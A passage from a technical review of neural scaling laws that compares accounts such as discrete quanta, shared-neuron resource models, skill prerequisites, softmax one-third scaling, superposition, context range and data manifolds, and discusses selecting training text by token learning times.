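| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 3.6% | 2.03 |

These percentages refer to the whole loss, because Mircea and colleagues set the floor to zero in their fits. A loss that approaches a floor also flattens on log-log axes, so part of the bend could come from a small network nearing the lowest loss it can reach.

After the bend, the changes in token losses cancelled less in the larger models, even though the average opposition between gradients was higher in those models. Mircea and colleagues suggest that the average is misleading. The larger models also had more parameters on which the gradients largely agreed, so they had more ways to improve many tokens at once.

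However, reduced cancellation explains only a small part of why larger models did better in these runs. At step 32, the 14-million-parameter model's loss was already 1.40 nats higher than the 472-million-parameter model's. The gap was 0.96 nats at step 8,192, soon after the bend, and about 1.08 nats at the end. So most of the larger model's advantage came before the slowdown, though the difference in slopes would matter more in a longer run.

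The optimiser also affects the cancellation. In a separate comparison of models with 144 million parameters, AdEMAMix, an optimiser that averages gradients over a longer history than Adam does, typically led to less cancellation after the bend and a steeper slope (0.050 instead of 0.043 on log-log axes). So the interaction between tokens isn't a fixed property of the text. Mircea and colleagues call these results preliminary.

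### Subtasks that share neurons

Subtasks can affect each other even when their gradients aren't opposed, if the network has to divide its neurons among them. Song, Liu and colleagues studied this in small networks in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). In their first experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to square a number, while a penalty on large weights switched off neurons that contributed little. They changed how many neurons stayed active by making the task more or less important relative to the penalty. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of active neurons.

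They then trained a network to square two numbers at once, with one square counting three times as much as the other. Each active neuron served only one subtask. The more important subtask had about 2.35 times as many neurons, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the number of active neurons grew. If every subtask keeps a fixed share of $N$ neurons and its loss is inversely proportional to the number of neurons it has, the total loss is proportional to $1/N$.

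To apply this to language models, Song and colleagues assume that $N$ grows in proportion to the network's width and that developers increase depth and width together. The number of parameters then grows as $N^3$, and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3. DeepMind measured about 0.34 for its Chinchilla models, but Song and colleagues say the match could be a coincidence. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 is far lower, though it isn't directly comparable because they set the floor to zero.

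The evidence is also indirect, because Song and colleagues changed the weight of the task in networks of fixed size instead of training networks of different sizes. They also assume that subtask losses add up even when one subtask uses the output of another. They tested this on a distance formula, where the network had to compute a sum of squares and then take its square root. The error fell faster than $1/N$ at first and as $1/N$ later. Their derivation requires the errors of the two stages to be independent, and they are unsure whether that was true in the experiment.

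If the resource model is right, no subtask requires a minimum network size, and the loss on every subtask falls gradually as the network grows. The exponent then comes from how the loss on a single subtask falls, not from how use frequencies are distributed. The total loss is still a sum of subtask losses, but each of these depends on which other subtasks are present. Suppose two subtasks use 80 and 40 neurons, and the training data gains a third subtask as important as the second. The same 120 neurons now divide into 60, 30 and 30, and the loss on each of the original two subtasks rises by a third.

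Retraining a network of the same size with one subtask removed would distinguish the two models. In the quantization model, the network uses the freed capacity to learn the next quantum on the list, and the quanta it already had stay the same. In the resource model, all the remaining subtasks improve a little. Each remaining subtask should keep the same number of training examples, because otherwise it might improve from extra training.

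### Skills that wait for one another

Skills can also delay each other through the optimiser. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rare problem took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

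To explain it, they model each skill as a direction in weight space at right angles to the others, so progress on one skill doesn't directly change the rest. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare skill is then roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. The result changes with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. Suppose a common skill has gradients of 0.9 and 0.9 on two parameters, and a rare skill has 0.1 and $-0.1$. The totals, 1.0 and 0.8, are both positive, as they would be without the rare skill, so the network makes no progress on it. Once the common skill's gradients shrink below 0.1, the signs of the totals match those of the rare skill, which then improves at full speed. Adam's behaviour lies between these two cases.

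Liu and colleagues summarise the effect in an equation. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate, and $N_0$ represents progress lost to noise. The denominator contains every skill, so each one speeds up as the others approach completion. Let $N_0$ be zero and the frequencies 0.9 and 0.1. When the network has learned 90% of the common skill, it has learned 23% of the rare one. It takes 1.7 times as long to reach 90% on the rare skill as on the common one, whereas independent exponential decays would give a ratio of 9.

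Independent exponential decays would also give 23%, because the shared denominator changes only how fast all the skills progress together. Plotting one skill's progress against another's therefore can't reveal this interaction. To detect it, a researcher would have to remove the common skill from the training data, without adding other examples, and see whether the network learns the rare one sooner.

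In this model, the network still learns skills in order of frequency and the loss still shows drops, but learning time is no longer proportional to $1/p_k$. In the extreme case, where each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns skills one at a time and takes equally long to learn each. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps is $a$, the same as for parameters. For $a = 0.4$, the exponent is 0.4, compared with 0.286 for independent quanta. Sequential learning might therefore explain some of the difference between 0.286 and the 0.45 measured on multitask sparse parity.

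The skills further down a power law are too similar in frequency for the network to learn them one at a time. When Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with several settings of Adam, the exponents for the best-performing settings tended to fall between the two predictions. The Chinchilla results don't settle the question either. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.25 if quanta are learned independently and 0.34 if they are learned strictly in sequence. DeepMind originally reported 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same experiments gave 0.37.

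If there are more skills than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. In simulations with 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, some skills were never learned, and others became worse than random guessing because a stronger skill moved the parameters in the wrong direction. This is one possible reason the loss on some tokens rises during training.

### Skills that need other skills

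The prerequisite in the invented example has a close counterpart in real experiments. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, say that a main limitation of multitask sparse parity is that its subtasks are independent. In their version of the task, several control bits can be on at once, and the network must then compute the parity of all the corresponding task bits together. Four simple subtasks used 4 bits each, and a composite subtask used all 16.

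When the training data contained all five subtasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within 2 billion examples. When it contained only the composite subtask, none of 40 did, even though they saw up to five times as many composite examples. This is probably because a network can first compute the parity of each group of 4 bits and then combine the four results, which is much easier than finding a 16-bit parity from scratch. Networks with two hidden layers, which suit this method, learned the composite subtask faster than networks with one. Including the simple subtasks in the data isn't always enough, since 13 of the 40 networks trained with them still failed to learn the composite one.

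Removing subtasks also changes the variety of the data, so a control is useful. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two 2-bit parities and on the 4-bit parity of the same bits. The network began to learn the 4-bit problem only after it had finished the other two. Difficulty alone might have explained that order, so they replaced the 4-bit problem with an equally hard one that used four different bits and didn't build on the other two. The network learned the new problem much later, so it must have used what it had learned about the smaller problems to learn the original one.

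When some skills are prerequisites for others, the most common skills may not be learned first. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the rarest of three skills was a prerequisite for the next, which was a prerequisite for the most common, and the rarest was learned first. A token's learning time then depends on the slowest skill in its chain, so the learning-time spectrum no longer reflects how often each skill is useful. Single tokens can still have sharp drops, and prerequisites might make them sharper. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a theory in which a network acquires a skill only if it has learned all of the skill's prerequisites and at least one related concept. If the prerequisites are independent, their probabilities multiply, as with answers that count only if every token is right. For a skill with five such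 prerequisites, raising the chance of having each one from 80% to 95% raises the chance of having all five from 33% to 77%.

### Skills without a place of their own

If quanta are separate modules, they might occupy separate neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite subtasks with no task bits in common, then removed the neurons that mattered least for one subtask. Even when they removed as many as they could without permanently harming that subtask, a little retraining often restored some of the network's performance on the other. The result varied with the seed, and in some networks the two subtasks separated cleanly.

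The overlap wasn't necessary for the task. When they trained the networks further on one composite subtask with a penalty that favoured using fewer neurons, they could remove more neurons, and the other subtask no longer came back.

They also removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python code. Choosing the parts that seemed least important for Python worked no better in the end than choosing them at random. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, although the method for estimating importance was crude. Its estimates for the channels that carry information between layers had almost no correlation with the measured effect of removing them.

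These results are evidence against each quantum having its own neurons. Skills could still be discrete, since a network could learn a skill suddenly and store it across many shared neurons. The results also complicate grouping tokens by gradients, which works best if different skills use different parameters. A researcher can check for overlap by removing one component at a time and recording the change in loss on several skills. In the parity networks, some neurons mattered for subtasks from both groups.

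### Testing for interactions in ordinary text

For language models, the most direct test is to retrain without one kind of text, such as worked arithmetic, and track the loss on other tokens that may depend on it. A second run should leave out an equal amount of unrelated text, to show the effect of having less data. Both runs need several seeds. Removing different amounts of arithmetic would also help. If arithmetic is a prerequisite for predicting answers in physics problems, halving it should delay improvement on both kinds of token, with the physics tokens improving only after the arithmetic ones.

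Researchers can use gradients to test for independence without retraining. They compute an update from examples of one skill alone, then, as in POLCA, use the gradient of the loss on tokens that need another skill to estimate whether the update would raise or lower that loss. The update should be the one the optimiser would actually make, since Adam can create interactions that the raw gradients don't show. This test can detect immediate interference but may miss a prerequisite. For example, before a network has learned the 4-bit parities, a small step towards them probably has almost no effect on the loss for the 16-bit parity. The benefit appears only later, when the network can combine them, so a result near zero early in training is not evidence that two skills are independent.

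## Testing rival explanations against the parts

The quantization model is one of several explanations for a power law in the aggregate loss. Others start from how networks turn scores into probabilities, the limited width of a network, how much earlier text a model can use, or the shape of the data. Because they all predict a power law in the aggregate, telling them apart requires measuring the component curves, but most measurements so far are of the aggregate loss.

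| Account | What it predicts for the component curves | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete quanta | Each part's loss stays level and then drops once, later for rarer parts | Losses on single tokens: some drop abruptly, many improve gradually or in several places |
| Softmax training dynamics | Every prediction problem keeps improving slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time | Total loss and total error of Pythia models |
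| Overlapping features | A wider network does better on nearly all features at once | Total loss, and the overlap between output vectors, in four model families |
| Context range | The loss at each position falls once there is enough data to detect dependencies of that length, and the curves coincide after rescaling | Losses by position on two datasets |
| Estimating probabilities | The loss in every context falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data | Total loss on random walks |
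| One continuous data manifold | All regions improve together, at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions | Regression on simulated data |

### Why one prediction problem can follow a power law

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $y_i$ into probabilities $q_i = e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$. No finite score produces a probability of exactly 1. If there are two options and the correct one's score is higher by $g$, the loss in nats is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which is close to $e^{-g}$ when $g$ is large. The gradient also shrinks to about $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows more slowly as the prediction improves, and the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A network trained on this one example therefore needs ten times as many steps to reach a probability of 99.9% as to reach 99%.

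Progress is slower still with many different inputs and shared weights. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 for networks that use softmax and cross-entropy to learn distributions with most of their probability on a few options.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, explain this exponent geometrically. In their model, a fixed rule scores the options for each input, and the option with the highest score is correct. Some inputs are clear cases and others are close to ties. Let $G$ be the lead of the correct option under the rule. A network that has found the rule's direction gives the correct option a lead of about $DG$, where $D$ is the size of its weights in that direction. With $D = 10$, its loss is 0.00005 nats on an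 input with $G = 1$ and 0.47 nats on an input with $G = 0.05$. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from inputs within a few multiples of $1/D$ of a tie, and the share of such inputs is proportional to $1/D$. Therefore

$$L \propto \frac1D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \propto -\frac{dL}{dD} \propto \frac{1}{D^2}, \qquad D \propto t^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto t^{-1/3}.$$

Halving the loss takes eight times as many steps. The derivation assumes only that the data include inputs arbitrarily close to a tie, not that the data follow a power law.

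Liu and colleagues tested their version by training a one-layer network to match the probabilities that a fixed network assigned to 128 options. When the target probabilities were nearly uniform, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were sharply peaked, it followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3. The exponent stayed the same when they added layers, used power-law data, or trained a small network to classify handwritten digits.

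One experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't fit their derivation. With weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, the weights stopped growing but the loss still fell with an exponent of 1/3. The improvement must have come from the weights turning towards the right direction. They offer only a heuristic reason why this would give the same exponent.

The power law describes the average loss over many inputs. The loss on a single input is $\log(1+e^{-DG})$, which falls much faster than a power law once $DG$ is well above 1. So this account also relies on averaging, here over inputs at different distances from a tie. The curves for single inputs are still very gradual. For an input near a tie, completing 90% of the improvement takes about 6,000 times as long as completing 10%, compared with 22 times as long for an exponential decay.

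### Fits to Pythia, and what they leave open

Liu and colleagues evaluated published checkpoints of the Pythia models on web text. They fitted the loss with a power law plus a constant for each model, measuring time as the sum of all step sizes so far. The early part of training did not fit, but in the later part the exponents were very close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes coincided after each model's constant was subtracted. The spread of the logits also grew with an exponent near 1/3 at first and then levelled off, as in the experiment with weight decay, which Pythia's training also used. OLMo models gave similar results.

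The theory requires peaked distributions, and there is only indirect evidence that text has them. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla fits, the entropy of the next token averages at most 1.69 nats, which is low enough to count as peaked in the one-layer model. But that average mixes contexts with one plausible continuation and contexts with hundreds. If the one-layer results carry over, the loss on tokens in open-ended contexts should approach its floor roughly exponentially, and the loss on tokens in peaked contexts should do so much more slowly. Sorting the test tokens by the entropy of a strong model's predictions would allow a test of this.

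Kühn and colleagues reproduced the loss fits but found that moving either end of the fitted range by one checkpoint could change the exponent by much more than the statistical error. They then looked at the share of tokens on which the model's top choice is wrong, which the earlier theory couldn't predict. If training only enlarges the weights, the order of the options never changes, so this error doesn't change either. In their own model, random noise from training on small batches keeps disturbing the weights, and the network gets an input wrong when the disturbance exceeds the correct option's lead. The disturbance stays the same size while $D$ grows, so the error also falls as $t^{-1/3}$.

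The theory therefore predicts that if the step size shrinks over training, the error falls faster because the noise shrinks too, but the loss falls more slowly because the weights grow more slowly. For a step size proportional to $t^{-1/2}$, the predicted exponents are 0.42 for the error and 0.17 for the loss. Simulations of the one-layer model agreed with the predicted error exponents.

Kühn and colleagues fitted Pythia's error between steps 2,000 and 79,000 with a power law plus a floor. The exponent for the 12-billion-parameter model was compatible with 1/3. Two smaller models had somewhat steeper curves, and the researchers could not establish why. They corrected their measure of time for Pythia's changing step size, but they call the correction heuristic because it comes from plain gradient descent and Pythia was trained with an adaptive optimiser. This fit is a weak test, because a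 power law with an adjustable floor, height and exponent can match many smooth curves over a fortyfold range of steps.

It is also a test of the total only. In an appendix, Kühn and colleagues work out what happens when the total is a sum over subtasks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Each subtask has its own separate weights. Its error stays near chance until the network has seen enough examples, and then falls as the cube root of the number of examples. If subtask $k$ has frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, the total error falls with exponent

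$$\min\left\{\frac13,\ \frac{a}{a+1}\right\}.$$

For $a = 0.4$, the overall exponent is 0.286, the same as in the quantization model, even though every subtask follows a one-third power law once it starts to improve. For $a = 1$, the overall exponent is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the quantization model, because the common subtasks improve too slowly for the overall loss to fall faster.

Even when the exponents agree, the remaining error comes from different subtasks in the two models. In the quantization model, all of it comes from subtasks the network has not yet learned. In the summed model with $a = 0.4$, suppose the network has passed the threshold for the first 1,000 subtasks, and each one's error starts at chance at the threshold and then follows the one-third law. About 70% of the remaining error then comes from those 1,000 subtasks. One could measure this share directly on synthetic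 data with known subtasks, though parity problems are a poor choice because their inputs have no near ties.

The appendix also suggests why Pythia might show an exponent of 1/3. A network of fixed size may have room for only the most common patterns. After enough training it has passed the threshold for all of them, and it slowly refines these while its error on the patterns it can't represent stays constant. Kühn and colleagues say that fits to the total cannot establish that Pythia is in this state.

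### Features that share dimensions

The one-third law concerns training time. Three of the same researchers had already proposed a different mechanism for network size in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A language model's internal vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions, while its vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens. If each token or concept needs its own direction, the directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this crowding "superposition". Using one feature then slightly activates others, and this interference adds to the loss.

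The experiments used a small network trained to compress a list of features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Changing the weight decay could make the network store few features or many.

When the network stored few features, it kept roughly the $m$ most common ones without interference and ignored the rest. The loss was the total frequency of the ignored features. When the $k$-th most common feature had frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, the loss fell as $m^{-a}$, as in the quantization model. Other frequency distributions did not produce a power law.

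When the network stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, whether feature frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. This is because when many more than $m$ vectors of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, their typical squared overlap can't be much smaller than $1/m$. It is about 0.001 with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.0005 with 2,000. Widening the network therefore reduces the interference on all the features together.

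Only about $m^2/2$ vectors can stay this close to perpendicular, and rarer features beyond that number overlap more. If the frequencies fall off steeply enough ($a$ above 0.5), the rare features dominate the loss and the exponent rises to about $2a$. Liu and colleagues found this rule by observation and can't derive where one regime gives way to the other. Token frequencies in real text have an exponent close to 1, so $a$ is close to zero and the predicted exponent is 1.

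They then examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The loss above a fitted constant fell as a power of the width $m$, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, where the number of parameters grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The mean squared overlap between the vectors in the output layer also fell roughly as $1/m$.

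The overlap measurement is limited evidence because random vectors in $m$ dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. It shows that the output vectors are crowded, but not that crowding causes the loss. The loss exponent is better evidence, but depth increases with width in these model families, so the exponent may not reflect width alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers must also contribute some loss, and suppose that it falls at a similar rate.

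The quanta and feature-interference explanations predict opposite effects from a small increase in width. If the network adds quanta one at a time, the loss changes a lot on a few tokens and stays the same on most others. If interference between features limits the network, the reducible loss falls by a similar proportion on nearly all tokens. The Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues recorded fit the second pattern somewhat better, but the model sizes were widely spaced, and polygenic tokens, whose loss depends on several quanta, would produce the same pattern. A clearer test would be to train models with several seeds at closely spaced widths and a fixed depth, then compare the improvement on common and rare tokens.

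### How far back a model can look

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that for a model of fixed size, loss falls roughly as a power law of the token's position in the context. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use. They also improved more over the first few tokens, which suggests that they extract more from a short context. However, modest-sized models trained on eight-token contexts beat the largest long-context models at the very early positions. The loss at one position therefore depends partly on how much capacity the network uses for other positions.

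Kaplan and colleagues could not say whether the power law over token positions came from the language or from the network. Henighan and colleagues found a similar trend, with an added constant, across video frames. They found no such trend for images, where the loss was highest on the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. But the loss on images still followed a power law in model size and compute, so a power law over positions can't be the general cause of scaling laws. The formula for language isn't settled, since *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fits the losses across positions with a hyperbola.

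Cagnetta and colleagues turned the position curves into a prediction for the data axis. A model can benefit from a token $n$ places back only if its training data contain enough evidence of a dependence over that distance. To measure the dependence, they compare how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart with how often it would occur by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table has a strength proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. With $P$ training tokens, sampling noise in the table is proportional to $P^{-1/2}$. The greatest usable distance $n^*$ is the one at which the pattern is as strong as the noise:

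$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto P^{-1/2}, \qquad n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second ingredient is the floor at each position, the entropy $H_n$ left after $n$ previous tokens. If it approaches its limit as $H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$, and the model makes good use of everything within its range, then

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

They tested this on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

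| Dataset | $\gamma$ (entropy) | $\beta$ (correlations) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| WikiText | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the usable range 3.7 times as long and so lower the reducible loss to about 64% of its previous value. When transformers were trained from scratch on different amounts of text, their loss followed the predicted slope on both datasets, as long as the context was longer than the usable range.

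The position curves gave a more demanding test. Ten times the context requires about 58 times the data on TinyStories, so the curves for different $n$ fall in different places. The theory implies that they have the same shape once each is stretched by the right amount:

$$\mathcal L_n(P) = n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(P/n^{2\beta}\right).$$

After this rescaling, the curves for all tested distances did lie close to a single curve $\ell$. Few of the other explanations have passed a test on the individual parts.

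The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it depends partly on the trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues get $\beta$ by counting token pairs, but nobody can count enough long passages to get $\gamma$, so they estimate it from the losses of the model with the most training data. Different architectures gave consistent values. The rescaling also multiplies the whole loss by $n^{\gamma}$, which treats the limiting entropy $H_\infty$ as negligible over the range tested. That range reached only a few tens of tokens, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds for contexts of 100,000 tokens and trillions of training tokens.

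The position curves share a shape after stretching, so those that drop later are proportionally wider. Wang and colleagues concluded from their sigmoid fits that token pulses have the same width in steps no matter when they occur. Their result describes single tokens over training steps, while each position curve is plotted against data and averages a great many tokens. Fitting single tokens on the data axis, grouped by the context they need, would show whether the widening comes from broader drops in individual tokens or from a wider spread of learning times within each group.

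### Whether the data need a power law

The quantization model and the context-range theory both start from power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) asked whether the loss would follow a power law if the data contained none. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on it. All nodes have similar numbers of links, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially, so neither follows a power law.

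The loss still followed power laws above a floor, with mean exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power-law fits had a mean squared error about 7 times smaller than exponential fits on the parameter axis and about 24 times smaller on the data axis.

A simple learner shows why this can happen. It predicts the walk by counting how often each node follows each other node. After $n$ visits to a node with $K$ possible next steps, its estimated probabilities are slightly off, which adds about $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats to the expected loss. This extra loss falls as $1/n$ at every node, and so does the total. The transformers improved more slowly than this baseline.

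In Hutter's lookup model, a finite set of equally common features gave an exponential learning curve because a learner can finish learning a fixed label. An estimate of a probability, however, keeps improving with more data. Ordinary text involves both kinds of learning. "The capital of France is" has one likely continuation, while "She ordered a" has many, and a model can keep refining their probabilities. If this refinement matters in language models, the loss curves of tokens with high floors should have longer tails than those of tokens with low floors.

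Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't. They also tested whether the data affect the exponent by training two-layer transformers on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before. The next two kinds came from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on real text, and the last was real text.

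| Training text | Approximate floor (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent fell by half as the text became more complex, while the data exponent changed little. So the kind of text affects scaling, at least with the number of parameters. The training set-up may matter too. With a more conventional rule for initial weights and step sizes, the parameter exponent on real text was 0.35 instead of 0.5, though the batch size and context length also differed.

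Their work also shows that it is unsafe to judge theories by small differences in exponents. Michaud and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia losses. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted those losses with a floor, the exponent nearly doubled and the fit was much closer. Any theory that relies on matching 0.083 has to be checked again.

### Separate clusters or one continuous surface

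Another family of theories has no discrete parts. It treats the data as points on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the network as an approximation to a function on that surface. If the surface has $D$ dimensions, halving the distance between the points where the network fits the function takes $2^D$ times as many points. The error then falls as a power law with exponent $c/D$, where $c$ is at least 4 for networks that fit the function with flat pieces. With $c = 4$, a parameter exponent of 0.35 would correspond to a surface of about 11 dimensions. The network improves everywhere at once if the data cover the surface evenly and the function is equally difficult throughout.

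*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) connects this picture with the quantization model. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a lattice and links neighbouring points at random, where a link means that the same function can handle both inputs. Percolation theory, the mathematics of such random links, describes the clusters that form. When links are rare, there are many separate clusters. As the density of links approaches a critical value, the cluster sizes follow a power law. Above that value, a single cluster contains most of the data.

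Each separate cluster acts as a quantum, since nothing learned on one helps with another. This could also explain the power law in use frequencies. For data with six or more dimensions, it fixes the exponent at $a = 1$. The single large cluster corresponds to the manifold theory.

Unlike the original quanta, each of Brill's clusters is a small manifold, of about four dimensions, on which the network has to approximate a function. A network can therefore lower its loss by starting on a new cluster or by improving on an old one. If the functions are easy, the number of clusters sets the exponents, and the loss falls as $N^{-a}$ with size and as $\mathcal D^{-a/(a+1)}$ with $\mathcal D$ training examples. If they are hard, improving on old clusters is the bottleneck, and both exponents equal $c/D$. For the simplest networks of the usual kind, $c/D = 1$, which is the boundary between the two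 cases for scaling with size.

With $a = 1$, these formulas give exponents of about 1 for size and 1/2 for data, well above those of language models. Only the data exponents can be compared directly, because Brill measures size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to the number of parameters. His theory also uses squared error on a regression problem.

The wide range of learning times in language models is evidence against a manifold on which all regions improve together. It doesn't rule out a single manifold, because the network would still learn densely sampled regions before sparse ones. If the data lie on one connected surface, extra training examples in one region should help most with similar inputs and gradually less with others, whereas if the data form separate clusters, the benefit should stop at the cluster's boundary.

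### Which accounts can be true together

Several of these mechanisms act on different scale axes and could operate in the same network. Superposition predicts how the loss falls with width and makes no prediction for data or steps. The softmax account predicts how it falls with training time and treats the effect of size as a constant. The two fit together if the contributions add:

$$L \approx E + \frac{A}{m} + \frac{B}{t^{1/3}}.$$

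The Pythia curves coincided after a constant was subtracted from each model's curve, which supports a sum of this kind. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the total is about as large as the largest of the separate limits. This account generalizes the quantization model, in which capacity, data or training time sets how far the network has got down a ranked list of patterns. Under this rule, a small model's curve should match a large model's until the small model reaches its own floor.

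A simple sum isn't exact either. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted DeepMind's Chinchilla results separately for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that variation arises because the separate fits have many more free parameters.

On the data axis, the one-third law and the context-range theory appear to disagree, because networks that see each text once need more data to train for longer, and 0.14 or 0.19 is far from 1/3. The floor could account for much of this gap. With a floor of 1.7 nats and a reducible loss of 1.5 nats, a curve with exponent 1/3 has a slope of only 0.16 on log-log axes unless the floor is subtracted. The two theories also describe different limits. One concerns the information in a limited amount of text, and the other concerns how quickly training can use it. Repeating a small text many times would ease the second limit without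 affecting the first, until the network starts to memorise.

The quantization model is harder to combine with the rest because it covers every axis. On the step axis, it differs most clearly from the softmax account in how long late drops last. If a token depends on one quantum, its loss should finish falling within a small multiple of the time at which it began to fall. A near tie in the softmax model should take thousands of times as long, so most of the decline would come after the end of any training run. The comparison requires tokens whose loss is still well above its floor late in training. It also requires several seeds, because noise can move predictions near a tie too.

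The discrete account does not guarantee sharp drops, though. Zou and colleagues call a frontier sharp when the zone of half-learned patterns becomes negligible relative to the number learned. But their data model follows the same rule as Hutter's lookup table, where the zone stays proportional to the number learned. For frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, the rank at which 90% of patterns are still missing is about nine times the rank at which 10% are missing, regardless of the amount of data. The scaling exponent is the same as for a sharp frontier, so only the component curves can show how wide the zone is.

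On the data axis, the quantization model and the context-range theory differ on which tokens' loss can still fall. If rarity is the main obstacle, as in the quantization model, rare patterns should remain unlearned even when the evidence is only a few tokens back. If the obstacle is range, the loss on short-range predictions should already be close to its floor. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss on TinyStories for predictions from up to 12 previous tokens, and it approached its floor faster than the total loss did, as their context-range theory predicts. But TinyStories has few rare names or facts. WikiText, which is drawn from Wikipedia, has many, and a lot of them depend only on the last few words, so the same measurement there would be a much harder test for the context-range theory.

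## Changing and forecasting the curve from its parts

Most of the evidence so far comes from splitting loss curves that researchers had already measured. Using the parts to predict something new is harder. Researchers can change some of the parts and check whether the total loss changes as expected, or forecast a total loss that nobody has measured yet.

### Choosing text by learning time

If a network learns each token at a particular time, a passage should be most useful when the network is about to learn many of its tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of text partway through training.

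They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated when it learned each of 1 billion tokens of candidate training text. A network has to process a whole passage to predict the tokens in it, so they reweighted samples of text instead of single tokens. Each sample's score was the share of its tokens that the reference model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They divided the samples into ten groups by score, then continued training from step 2,000 with more text from the highest groups and less from the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

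In a second experiment, they adjusted the mix throughout training. They fitted a power law to each sample's loss curve and extrapolated it to predict how much that sample's loss would fall at each stage. They then trained a new model on 5 billion tokens. After the first 1,000 steps, they kept shifting the mix towards the samples with the largest predicted falls. This model reached the same validation losses about 1.12 times faster than one trained on the ordinary mix.

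These gains are modest. If the loss falls with a step exponent of 0.1, training 11% longer lowers the reducible loss by only about 1%. The measurements also take compute. Scoring a billion tokens at ten checkpoints, for example, takes about as much compute as training on 3.3 billion tokens, while a 1.12-fold speedup on a 5-billion-token run saves about half a billion tokens of training. The method therefore saves compute overall only if many runs use the same text, as Wang and colleagues intend.

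The second experiment uses only the average loss of each sample, not the learning times of tokens, so its success is not evidence that the losses of single tokens drop suddenly.

The first experiment does use learning times to select samples, but the gain could come from a change in the mix of text types. Books and web pages tend to have early learning times and code late ones, so selecting by learning time also changes their proportions. A control run could match those proportions but choose samples at random within each type. Another could rank samples by how far their average loss fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800, without fitting any token curves. If this ranking worked equally well, the token-level split would add nothing in practice.

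### Moving the drops in arithmetic

Wang and colleagues tested the idea more closely on their arithmetic task. They first checked whether the order of learning carries over between the two training mixes, one with equal numbers of each length and one with mostly short problems. They ranked the test problems that both networks had learned by when each network learned them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, but matched less closely for problems learned late. Since both networks learned short problems before long ones, length alone could account for much of this correlation. The correlation among problems of the same length would show whether the shared order reflects anything besides length.

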